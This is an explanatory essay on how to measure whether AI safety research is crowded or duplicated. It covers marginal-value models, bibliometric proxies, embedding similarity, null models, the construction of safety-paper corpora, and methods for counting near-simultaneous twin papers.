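# Measuring duplicated effort and falling novelty in AI safety research

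## What crowding means and why papers are counted to detect it

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems trustworthy, reliable and secure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report that grew out of a 2025 scientific conference, defines "safe" in those terms. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists tasks for the field that include evaluating systems, assessing the risk that people lose control of them, and developing methods to specify what a system should do and verify that it does it.

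The number of safety papers has risen fast, and some people argue that parts of the field are now crowded, meaning that so many researchers work on one topic that each added person or paper may contribute less. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model are computing, is an obvious candidate. Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said the topic had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

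Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that machine learning as a whole has so many researchers that even those in specialised subfields are bound to study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. Their example is GoogLeNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks that separate teams developed independently and in parallel. They considered this kind of overlap a fairly small loss. They worried more about failed attempts, which are rarely published, so other teams spend money and computing time repeating them. These claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with only one example and no count of duplicated work.

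Nobody appears to have measured duplication or falling novelty within safety research. Existing measurements come from other fields, such as structural biology or computer science in general, and apply to safety research only to the extent that it resembles those fields.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who call a topic crowded may mean that it has many papers, that some of them duplicate one another, that the newer ones are less novel, or that one more paper would add little value. Each of these can be true without the others.

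A field can add papers for decades without narrowing. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) drew the ten most distinctive keywords from the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer-science papers. They measured how evenly the field spread its attention over these keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one keyword gets all of it. The coefficient hardly moved from 1990 until 2017, although computer science was growing for most of that period, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. A narrower set of keywords doesn't amount to duplication either, since a thousand papers about language models may address a thousand different questions.

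A novelty score that compares papers with earlier literature can miss duplicated effort. If two teams publish the same new idea in the same month, both papers will score as novel, even though only one was needed.

Papers with little novelty can still be valuable. Karl and colleagues thought machine learning would benefit immensely if more researchers re-implemented existing methods and compared them properly. They blamed the shortage of such work on incentives, since a researcher who proposes a new method is much more likely to be published. A novel paper can also have little value, since an idea may be untried because nobody had a reason to try it.

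### What one more team adds

A researcher choosing a topic, or a funder, needs to know its marginal value, which is what one more paper or researcher would add. Average value is the topic's total contribution divided by the number of people already working on it. Arguments about crowded topics often confuse the two. Someone defends interpretability by listing what it has taught us, which is evidence of average value, while the critic is asking what the next hire would add. Both can be right, because a topic can have high average value and low marginal value. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an interpretability team, is explicitly about marginal value. It urges more researchers to take up its pragmatic approach and points them to important, neglected problems outside the classic version of the topic.

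A small model makes the gap between the two quantities visible. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagined an engineering problem with many possible approaches, each with the same probability of success, p. Put one team on each approach. The nth team makes a difference only if all the teams before it fail, which happens with probability (1−p)^(n−1), and it then succeeds, which happens with probability p. So the nth team adds

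p(1−p)^(n−1)

to the chance that somebody solves the problem. With p = 0.3 the numbers run as follows.

| Teams at work | Added by the last team | Chance that someone succeeds | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.510 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.657 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.760 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.832 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.972 | 0.097 |

With five teams, the average per team is 0.166, more than twice what the fifth team adds. With ten teams, the average is eight times what the tenth adds. Anyone who judged the topic by its average would keep recommending it long after additional teams had stopped adding much.

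A problem can have a low margin without having too many people working on it. Scherer's rule is to add approaches as long as the expected gain from the next one exceeds its cost, and that gain depends on what a solution is worth. With p = 0.3, the rule justifies ten teams if a solution is worth a hundred times the cost of one team, and sixteen if it is worth a thousand times that cost. People who think a safety problem is enormously important can therefore accept that a topic is crowded and still want more people working on it, although a tenfold rise in the stakes justifies only six more teams in this example.

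The difficulty of the problem matters just as much. At p = 0.3, the third team already adds less than half of what the first did, while at p = 0.05 the contribution doesn't fall that low until the fifteenth team. Edison is said to have tested 1,600 filament materials for his lamp, and with such a low chance of success per attempt, the fiftieth was hardly less useful than the first. Twenty papers on one question may therefore be too many or too few, depending on how hard the question is.

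All of this depends on assumptions, most of which Scherer set out himself. The assumptions are that the teams work on the same problem, that their chances of success are equal and independent, so one team's failure is no evidence about another's prospects, and that any success solves the problem completely, making further successes redundant. Under the last assumption, confirming a result has no value. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, set confirmation aside in a footnote as "a different matter altogether".

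Independence is probably the weakest of these. Researchers read the same papers and tend to try the same things. In the extreme case where two attempts must succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing, and the formula overstates its value. Dasgupta and Maskin analysed two rivals competing for a winner-take-all prize and concluded that competition leads them to choose projects that are too similar. But the formula can also understate the value of an extra attempt. Suppose a problem has five candidate solutions, exactly one of which works, and five teams take one each. Each team, including the fifth, then adds 0.20 to the chance of solving the problem. Whether a topic with many researchers is crowded in the sense that matters therefore depends a good deal on how different their approaches are.

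The formula also leaves out time. In Scherer's example, ten approaches each have a 0.20 chance of success, which gives a 0.89 chance that at least one works. Teams reach that figure in one period if they run all ten at once, and in ten periods if they run them one after another. Extra teams may therefore bring success sooner even where they make it only slightly more likely. Dasgupta and Maskin also held that parallel research need not be wasteful. They argued that where outcomes are uncertain, society usually does better with several projects running than with one, and should expect some duplicate discoveries as a result.

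### Why researchers count papers

None of the quantities in the model can be observed directly. Nobody knows p for an unsolved safety problem or can say with much confidence what a solution would be worth. The marginal value of a paper is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, and researchers can observe only one of them. Even the number of attempts is uncertain. As Dasgupta and Maskin noted, historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed to make a discovery, so a list of duplicate discoveries understates the duplicated effort.

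Each paper leaves a record of its date, authors, text and references, and of the later papers that cite it. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, uses these records to calculate proxies, which are countable things that stand in for what researchers cannot measure directly.

A proxy can be a poor measure of what it stands for. In machine learning, a well-known proxy is predictive performance, which Karl and colleagues describe as a measurable stand-in for a paper's worth. They cite a review of 2,212 studies that proposed models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers looked closely at the 62 most promising and found none clinically useful. Proxies for the same thing can also move differently. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways of measuring research productivity and finds that they do not rise and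 fall together. For example, scientists who work with AI tools publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics scientists collectively study shrinks by 4.63 percent. These figures are for science as a whole, not safety research.

Tests of the crowding claim use seven proxies. The most direct is a count of twin papers, in which separate teams present essentially the same idea at nearly the same time. Scooping rates measure how often a team loses priority because another team publishes the same result first. This loss matters because science, as *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) describes it, rewards the first discoverer at the expense of everyone else with the same goal. A novelty score measures how far a paper departs from earlier work, for instance through the new terms it introduces. Text similarity measures how closely passages in new papers resemble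 those in older ones.

Citation concentration is the degree to which citations go to a small share of papers, and it too is usually measured with the Gini coefficient. The disruption index runs from −1 to 1 and is high when later papers cite a work without also citing what that work built on. The share of restatements is the proportion of papers that repeat claims others have already established and add no meaningful new test. A replication is not a restatement, because it deliberately tests an earlier claim again.

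Simultaneous discovery can leave quite different records in different fields. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together counts based on a survey of scientists, deposits in a database of protein structures, new keywords in evolutionary medicine, and disputes between patent applicants. Safety research has papers and preprints but no equivalent of the protein database, so anyone checking whether two papers contain the same idea has to look at the text. Counts of publications and citations help little with this, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) notes the same limit for AI research in general.

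### Comparing texts, and allowing for chance

No one can read every pair of papers in a large collection, so researchers use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Because of the model's training, texts about related things get similar numbers even when they share few words. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) looked for repetition in more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, turning each passage of about 160 words into a list of 768 numbers.

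It helps to picture each list as an arrow. With two numbers the arrow lies on a sheet of paper, and with 768 it lies in a space that nobody can draw, but the geometry is the same. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction comes from multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding the products. The bottom is the length of one arrow times the length of the other. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The arrows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and give 0. The arrows' lengths don't affect the score, so (6, 8) scores exactly 1 against (3, 4).

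Doron-Arad and Mossel counted two passages as a match only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.84 and they passed several other checks, including one on shared vocabulary. They repeated the analysis with other cut-offs between 0.82 and 0.90. A high cosine similarity is good evidence that two passages cover closely related material, but weaker evidence that they make the same contribution, since passages reporting opposite results on the same question may well score high too. Doron-Arad and Mossel make the same distinction, noting that an author can report a new finding in stock phrases and that unusual wording need not express a new idea.

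Each of these measures will also detect some overlap in a healthy field. Researchers therefore need a null model, a calculation of what the measure would show if only chance or field growth affected it. If any two papers from the same year have the same tiny chance of being twins, the expected number of twins grows with the number of pairs. Doubling the field from 100 papers a year to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, so the expected number of twins roughly quadruples and the number per paper doubles. The extra twins are real duplicates, but they don't show that researchers have started to think more alike or that the topic is running out of ideas.

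Comparing new papers with a fixed number of earlier ones can remove the effect of a field's growth. Doron-Arad and Mossel compared each year's papers in each field with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years, however many existed. To check that their method didn't find similarity where there was none, they also compared bioinformatics papers with papers on climate change, and the similarity was near zero. To test whether a trend over time could be due to chance, they tried every possible order of their eleven years. Only 720 of the 39,916,800 orders fitted a pattern of stability followed by a steady rise at least as well as the true order did.

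The result can depend on the choice of baseline. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) compares the reference lists of computer-science survey papers, which summarise the literature on a topic. Surveys on similar topics shared more than 60 percent of their citations after 2022, while two surveys picked at random shared less than 1 percent. Surveys of the same topic ought to cite many of the same papers, so a fairer baseline is the overlap between such surveys before 2022, which was under 40 percent. The rise from that baseline is still sizeable, but it is based on a sample of only "several papers" for each year.

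## Choosing and cleaning the set of safety papers

Testing safety research for duplication requires a corpus, the set of papers to analyse, and there is no standard one for safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had to write its own definition of safety research because the field has no authoritative journal and the leading repositories have no single category for it. Other researchers have also written their own definitions, and the resulting sets range from 80 papers to more than 50,000.

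A 2026 tracker of three large machine-learning conferences is a good place to start because its data, prompts and code are public. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 papers), although 2026 is a partial year without NeurIPS. This growth makes a null model essential, since the number of possible pairs of safety papers within a year rose from 36 to 498,501.

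### Where to draw the line around safety

Definitions of safety research vary widely. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. ETO tried to capture "everything in the ballpark". In *Still a drop in the bucket*, it counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research, and warned that the total includes some false positives. Its earlier post, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022. Newer figures in its *AI safety* imply about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024, since the 11,829 articles with American authors make up 21 percent of the total.

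These totals cover different venues and years, so differences between them can't be attributed to the definition alone. Applying two definitions to the same papers gives a better comparison. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broad definition that includes robustness and interpretability. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a narrower one, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The two corpora share 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety. Only 27.3 percent of them, or about 510, were safety papers under Silva's definition. Another 31.0 percent were classed as reliability and explanation, and 32.1 percent as general machine learning, often because they used safety vocabulary in a different sense.

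A narrow definition can also make the field appear to grow faster. ETO's broad count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023 (up 312 percent), while the tracker's narrower count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023, from 9 papers to 101. The small starting figure explains some of that increase, but a broad definition also includes older subjects that already had a large literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers under a broad definition and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data.

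### Venues, preprints and forum posts

Silva covered ten conferences: the tracker's three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics. Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). The tracker has 26 (0.7 percent) and 744 (6.1 percent) for the same years. Silva's extra conferences probably explain most of the difference between the 2025 counts, because the percentages are close and the two datasets have almost the same number of accepted papers at the conferences they both cover. The ethics conferences contributed only 63 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers.

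The similar shares are weaker confirmation than they seem, because both projects could easily make the same mistakes. They both used DeepSeek language models and sorted papers into nearly identical classes.

The tracker's makers acknowledge its limits. Conference proceedings leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which together contain a large part of safety research. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, and the boundaries between safety and truthfulness, explainability and fairness are unclear. The tracker also doesn't score papers on their relevance to the gravest risks. Its coverage of some topics is especially thin. It has five papers on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. It has nine on control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to, and nine is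 too few to judge whether control research is crowded.

Adding preprints and forum posts would fill some of these gaps and create new problems. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because many authors post a paper while a conference is still reviewing it, so the same work could enter the corpus twice. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh relied mainly on two databases of peer-reviewed work and followed citations from 11 influential papers to find more. They acknowledged missing preprints and discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers post. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* combined preprints with Alignment Forum posts from 2012 to 2022. An apparent decline in alignment preprints in recent years turned out to come from a fault in its data.

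Databases can also leave out whole organisations. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but found no papers from Anthropic in it, so they collected those from the company's website. Their corpus of 1,178 safety and reliability papers covers five companies and six American universities, and includes research on systems already in use.

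Missing papers distort measures of duplication more than counts of papers, because a matching pair can be found only if both papers are in the corpus. A corpus with a random 80 percent of the field's papers contains 64 percent of the matching pairs, and one with 50 percent contains a quarter of them.

Here are the main counts side by side.

| Count | Where it looked | Period | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
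| Delaney and colleagues | Three AI companies | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases, plus citation searches | To November 2023 | 383 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Eleven companies and universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 |
| 2026 tracker | Three conferences | 2019 to 2026 (partial) | 2,328 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020 to 2025 (partial) | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
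| ETO | Broad research database | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 |

CSET has also used citations to group publications into clusters, in its Map of Science. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched the map for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (how a system can learn what people want it to do). They found eight clusters with a significant amount of such work. Counting the papers in these clusters would not give the total number of safety papers, since a cluster can include papers on other subjects and safety papers can appear elsewhere.

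ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a variant in which two researchers found eighteen clusters where at least a quarter of the papers matched keywords for trustworthy AI. Their own paper, CSET's *Who Cares About Trust?*, points out that clusters include relevant papers that use none of the keywords. Using clusters to study crowding is circular, because the citation links that decide which papers enter the corpus will also influence any citation measure that researchers then apply to it. Clusters may also separate two groups that work on the same problem but cite different predecessors.

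### What the classifier lets in

Keyword searches alone let in too many unrelated papers. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. On a hand-labelled test set, the safety terms matched 90.7 percent of the safety papers but also 41.3 percent of the unrelated ones. The search left 11,831 papers, which a language model then narrowed to 6,442 on safety or ethics.

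Silva used a language model from the start, in two passes. In the first, Silva kept any doubtful paper, which gave 3,172 candidates for the safety class. In the second, the model classified each paper by how central safety was to it, and Silva dropped those in which safety was a side note. This removed 31 percent of the candidates and left 2,182.

This screening step was also the least reliable. When Silva repeated it on a sample of safety and ethics papers with a model from another developer, the two models agreed 85 percent of the time. But most papers pass, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, and an alternative statistic was 0.79. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements. The screening is probably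 sound overall, but a duplication study should check whether its result also holds for all 3,172 candidates.

Small error rates matter because safety papers are rare. About 53,500 of the papers in the tracker's corpus are on other subjects. A model that wrongly labelled 1 percent of them as safety would add 535 papers, equal to nearly a quarter of the safety papers in the tracker. Mislabelled papers tend to make a field look more varied than it is, because they have little in common with the papers that belong there.

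### How concentrated the topics are

The tracker sorts its safety papers into 17 subdomains. The two largest are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training (ways of training a model to behave as intended), with 457. Together they make up 47.9 percent of the papers. Next are adversarial robustness with 298, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286, safeguards with 199, and scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) with 164. The other eleven subdomains contain 267 papers in total.

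A common way to summarise such a distribution is to square each subdomain's share and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₇²

Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, a share of 0.282, which contributes 0.080 when squared. The squared shares of all 17 subdomains add up to about 0.164. This sum, H, is the probability that two papers drawn at random with replacement come from the same subdomain. Its inverse, 1/H, is 6.1, so the field is as concentrated as one with about six topics of equal size.

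The result depends heavily on how the tracker's makers divided the field into subdomains. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal with attacks on models or defences against them, so someone else might reasonably combine the three. They might just as reasonably split interpretability into two topics.

| Grouping | H | Equivalent number of equal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker's 17 subdomains | 0.164 | 6.1 |
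| Adversarial robustness merged with red-teaming | 0.195 | 5.1 |
| Both merged with safeguards as well | 0.238 | 4.2 |
| Interpretability split into two equal halves | 0.124 | 8.1 |

The same papers can thus appear to cover anything from four topics to eight, depending on the categories used. Silva's data show the same effect with existing categories. The 2,182 papers are equivalent to 4.9 equally sized topics when sorted into 19 subdomains, and to 4.1 when sorted into the seven groups that contain those subdomains. Relabelling can also change the Gini coefficient. Comparisons over time therefore need the same categories throughout.

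Even with fixed categories, topic concentration is no better a measure of duplication than keyword concentration. The nine control papers could all test the same idea. A topic's share of papers can also fall while its number of papers rises. In Silva's corpus, interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, but grew from 19 papers to about 417. If researchers hinder one another's work, the increase in the number of papers matters more than the fall in share.

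### Removing repeated copies of the same work

Merging different versions of the same paper has to come before measuring similarity. A preprint and its conference version have nearly the same text, so any similarity measure will give them a near-perfect score. If half the papers in a corpus of 1,000 also appear as preprints, there would be 500 such pairs, none of them evidence that two teams had the same idea.

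Strauss and colleagues merged entries with the same title and generally kept the peer-reviewed version. Matching on titles is simple but misses renamed papers. The tracker's makers couldn't retrieve the full text of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because the titles had changed before publication. Comparing authors and abstracts as well should catch many of these. The merged record should also keep the date of the earliest version, because a conference date can fall months after an idea became public, which would make it harder to test who had the idea first.

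Strauss and colleagues also give a smaller total of 693 papers, which they reach by dividing credit for each paper rather than by removing duplicates. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half a paper. These fractions help show which institutions do the research, but they are no use for comparing texts, because each paper has to be compared in full however its credit is divided.

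Resubmission can produce many false duplicates. Kashnitsky, Kandala and colleagues (2021), in *How near-duplicate detection improves editors' and authors' publishing experience*, examined 4.6 million manuscripts from all fields submitted to the publisher Elsevier between January 2018 and October 2020. They broke each text into short overlapping pieces and divided the number of pieces two texts shared by the number of distinct pieces across the two. They counted a result above 0.8 as a near-duplicate. A quarter of the manuscripts had an earlier near-duplicate, but in over 90 percent of the near-duplicate title pairs, one manuscript was a resubmission after a journal had rejected the other. Only 2.5 percent of manuscripts were under consideration at more than one journal at once.

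A corpus of accepted papers avoids most resubmissions because it excludes rejected versions. Preprints can still introduce duplicates, since authors may post the same work again under a new title. Kashnitsky and colleagues' method would miss a rewritten manuscript because it compares only wording.

Rewritten papers have become a serious problem at AI conferences. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas et al., 2026) describes how the organisers of the 2026 AAAI conference checked 22,423 manuscripts for dual submission, which means sending the same or very similar work for review more than once at the same time. Some pairs of manuscripts were identical. Others presented the same solution in different words, sometimes with identical results under a new name for the method. Some pairs gave slightly different solutions to the same problem without comparing them. There was also "salami slicing",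 in which authors spread one piece of work over several papers.

The organisers focused on pairs of submissions with at least one author in common. Software first scored the similarity of titles and abstracts. A language model then compared the full texts and rated their overlap from 0 to 5, and people reviewed the worst cases. The organisers rejected 141 submissions, or 0.6 percent of the total. They had no time to check every suspicious pair and thought the true number was probably in the thousands. These figures cover AI submissions generally, and nobody has published a separate rate for safety.

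Their data suggest that an analyst should separate pairs of papers that share an author from pairs that don't before counting duplicates. Among 16,770 pairs of AAAI manuscripts with a shared author, the language model rated 298 (1.8 percent) at 4 or 5. The organisers also gave it 18,250 pairs with no shared author, choosing those with the most similar abstracts, and it rated only 41 (0.2 percent) that high. Papers by authors who repeat themselves could therefore easily outnumber similar papers by separate teams in a count of duplicates. However, the comparison probably understates honest coincidences, because the prompt asked the model to look for malicious attempts to get round the rules.

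Abstracts were an unreliable guide to full texts. For the pairs with shared authors, the correlation between abstract similarity and the language model's rating was only about 0.5. The software also rescaled the similarity scores separately for each venue, so a score of 0.9 at one conference wasn't equivalent to 0.9 at another. In a study of safety papers, rescaling each year separately could likewise create or hide a trend.

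Whether to keep overlapping papers by the same authors depends on what the study measures. These papers provide no evidence on whether separate teams are duplicating one another's work, so a study of that should exclude them. But a study of how much new material the literature contains should keep them, because a paper split off from a larger project (a "salami slice") may give readers little they didn't already have.

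### Overlap with AI ethics

Even a clean safety corpus can miss duplicated work if one of the two matching papers is in the literature on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller studied how separate the safety and ethics communities are by building a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the corpus. They then labelled authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community.

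The 83.1 percent figure measures co-authorship, not citations. Roytburg and Miller caution that it reflects social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between people who never write together. It also seems to leave out the mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network, because the separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) combine to exactly 83.1 percent if we count only links among authors with a single label. Random links among those authors would stay within one community about half the time, so the separation is real, but the figure describes only the less connected half of the network.

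This separation can hide overlap because the two communities use different words for related problems. Roytburg and Miller point out that safety researchers working on interpretability and ethics researchers working on transparency both want to make opaque models understandable. Similarly, scalable oversight and accountability both concern reliable human supervision. Yet Silva found that only 8.8 percent of safety papers used any ethics vocabulary when describing harm. A search for one community's keywords will often miss the other's papers, and researchers who rarely work together have fewer chances to notice that they are repeating each other's work.

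Several papers in Silva's corpus show how this could happen. They found that measures such as filtering toxic language, or training models to be harmless, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These measures belong to safety research, but the papers were presented as ethics, and Silva's classifier labelled them as ethics. If a safety team now published the same finding, it would appear new in a corpus restricted to safety. A duplication study should therefore compare safety papers with ethics papers too, at least on topics such as interpretability and alignment training where the two fields meet. These examples don't prove that the fields duplicate each other, since their researchers may mostly study different questions.

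## Counting near-simultaneous papers on the same idea

Twin papers are the most direct sign that separate teams are duplicating work, but counting them requires a rule for when two papers present the same idea. People have argued about that rule for a century. In 1922 Ogburn and Thomas published a list of 148 simultaneous discoveries, which critics attacked for being vague about what counted as one, according to *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the innovation researcher Michaël Bikard.

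### What makes two papers twins

Two papers can be counted as near-simultaneous work on the same idea if they share no authors, make the same central claim or introduce the same method, and first appeared publicly within a fixed period of each other. There must also be no sign that either team knew of the other's work before finishing its own.

A sensible limit on the gap between two papers counted as simultaneous is about the length of a typical project. If a study takes six months, a team that publishes four months after another must have started before the other paper was public, but a team that publishes a year later may have been responding to it. A strict limit will still exclude some pairs that others call simultaneous. *All roads lead to Rome* (2024) treats two statistical methods as simultaneous and independent discoveries. One infers population structure from genetic data, and the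 other, latent Dirichlet allocation, finds topics in collections of text. The genetics paper came out in 2000 and the journal article on the topic method in 2003, so a one-year limit would exclude the pair.

Many databases record only the year of publication, so the maximum gap between papers counted as simultaneous varies with the time of year. Two papers published d months apart have a d/12 chance of falling in different calendar years. Counting by year therefore misses a quarter of the pairs published three months apart, but counts papers from January and December of the same year as simultaneous.

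The phrase "same idea" can also be read broadly or narrowly. Suppose two teams each ask whether a language model behaves better when it believes someone is watching. On a broad reading, they have the same idea because they ask the same question. A narrower reading also requires the same kind of test, and the narrowest requires the same result as well. An analyst should choose one reading before looking at any pairs of papers, and have two people judge each pair separately.

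The condition about whether the teams knew of each other's work is the hardest to check. A citation or acknowledgement shows that one team knew of the other, but teams may have been in contact even if their papers contain neither. Grens's *Simultaneous Release* describes scientists who coordinate the submission of overlapping manuscripts. In an airport in 2012, Chris Burge of MIT told Ben Blencowe, a leader in the same specialty, about a study Burge's group was doing. Two papers published on the same day may therefore come from teams in close contact.

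### How many twins chance would produce

Some twins will appear even if nobody follows a fashion and nobody is short of ideas. Suppose n papers appear in a year, and each team picks one of K equally likely ideas without regard to the others. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of papers, and each pair has a 1/K chance of sharing an idea, so the expected number of twin pairs is

n(n−1) / 2K

A given paper escapes having a twin only if all the other n−1 papers are on different ideas. The chance that it has at least one twin is therefore

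1 − (1 − 1/K)^(n−1)

With 1,000 possible ideas, growth alone has a dramatic effect.

| Papers in the year | Expected twin pairs | Papers with a twin | Different ideas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9% | 95 |
| 300 | 45 | 26% | 259 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 63% | 632 |

The teams choose ideas the same way in every row, but ten times as many papers produce a hundred times as many pairs. In the last row, 368 of the 1,000 papers repeat an idea from an earlier paper. The last paper to appear has a 37 percent chance of covering a new idea, compared with 91 percent when there are 100 papers.

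Counting pairs exaggerates duplication when several teams publish the same idea, since six such papers make fifteen pairs. Studies should therefore also report the share of papers that belong to at least one pair.

The expected number of pairs in this calculation depends heavily on the time window and on how broadly "same idea" is defined. If 1,000 papers appear evenly over twelve months, the chance that a randomly chosen pair appears within w months of each other is 2(w/12) − (w/12)². A broader definition of "same idea" lowers K, the number of distinct ideas, because it merges ideas that a narrower one separates. Here are the expected pairs for K = 1,000 and K = 250.

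| Maximum gap between papers | Narrow reading (K = 1,000) | Broad reading (K = 250) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 319 |
| 3 months | 219 | 874 |
| 6 months | 375 | 1,499 |
| 12 months | 500 | 1,998 |

An analyst could thus report 80 pairs or nearly 2,000 for the same papers.

Nobody knows K for safety research, but an analyst can estimate it from one year and use it to predict another. Imagine that someone read all 101 safety papers that the 2026 conference tracker lists for 2023 and found five twin pairs. There are 5,050 possible pairs, so K would be about 1,010. With the same K, the tracker's 744 papers from 2025 should contain about 274 twin pairs. Finding 280 would then mean that the field had grown, and finding 800 would mean that researchers had bunched together. (The five is invented, since nobody has made this count.)

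Keeping the number of ideas, K, fixed is probably too pessimistic, because new systems and results raise new questions. If K grows in proportion to the number of papers, n, the share of papers with a twin stays almost constant. In this simple model, the crowding claim means that the number of papers is growing faster than the number of ideas worth writing about.

Ideas also differ in popularity. If idea i attracts a share pᵢ of the papers, two papers match with probability

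H = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

and the expected number of pairs is H × n(n−1)/2. H is the concentration measure used earlier for the tracker's subdomains, applied now to single ideas. Suppose that ten fashionable ideas each attract 5 percent of the papers and the other 990 share the remaining half equally. H then rises from 0.001 to about 0.025, as if the field had only 40 equally popular ideas.

| | Pairs, 100 papers | Pairs, 1,000 papers | With a twin, 100 papers | With a twin, 1,000 papers |
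|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ideas equally popular | 5 | 500 | 9% | 63% |
| Ten ideas attract half the papers | 125 | 12,600 | 52% | 70% |

Fashion multiplies the number of pairs by 25 in both columns. At 1,000 papers, it barely changes the share of papers with a twin, because growth has already made that share high. Such uneven popularity is plausible. Clancy reports that in structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracts almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

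The calculation also ignores that teams read one another's papers. A researcher who sees that an idea is taken will often drop it, which reduces the number of near-simultaneous papers. Those that still appear should therefore come mostly from teams that were already working on the idea when the earlier paper became public. Fields where people post results quickly should have fewer of them, other things being equal.

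### New terms that several papers introduce at once

Several methods can pick out candidate twins without anyone reading every paper. One looks for technical words that enter a field through more than one paper in the same year. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, tried this on 6,456 papers by people with an interest in that field. For each paper, they listed the words that were significantly more frequent than in general American English. They treated the words from 1991 to 2006 as already known, and for each year from 2007 they looked for words that had not appeared in any earlier year. A word counted as a simultaneous innovation if at least two papers introduced it in the same year and it appeared in every later year.

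Only five words passed: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Twenty-two papers had introduced them. Painter and colleagues then checked whether these papers shared authors or cited each other. Four of the six "epigenome" papers had authors in common, so those six counted as three separate events, which reduced the total from 22 papers to 19 events.

Clancy also gets a much higher figure by counting new keywords that reappeared in at least one later year. Of these 3,488 keywords, 197 (5.6 percent) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Requiring a word to reappear every year instead of once cuts the simultaneous cases from 197 to five. Clancy notes that the 5.6 percent includes cases where the same authors used a new word in two of their papers, and thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible. That is a guess, but a reasonable one given what happened to "epigenome".

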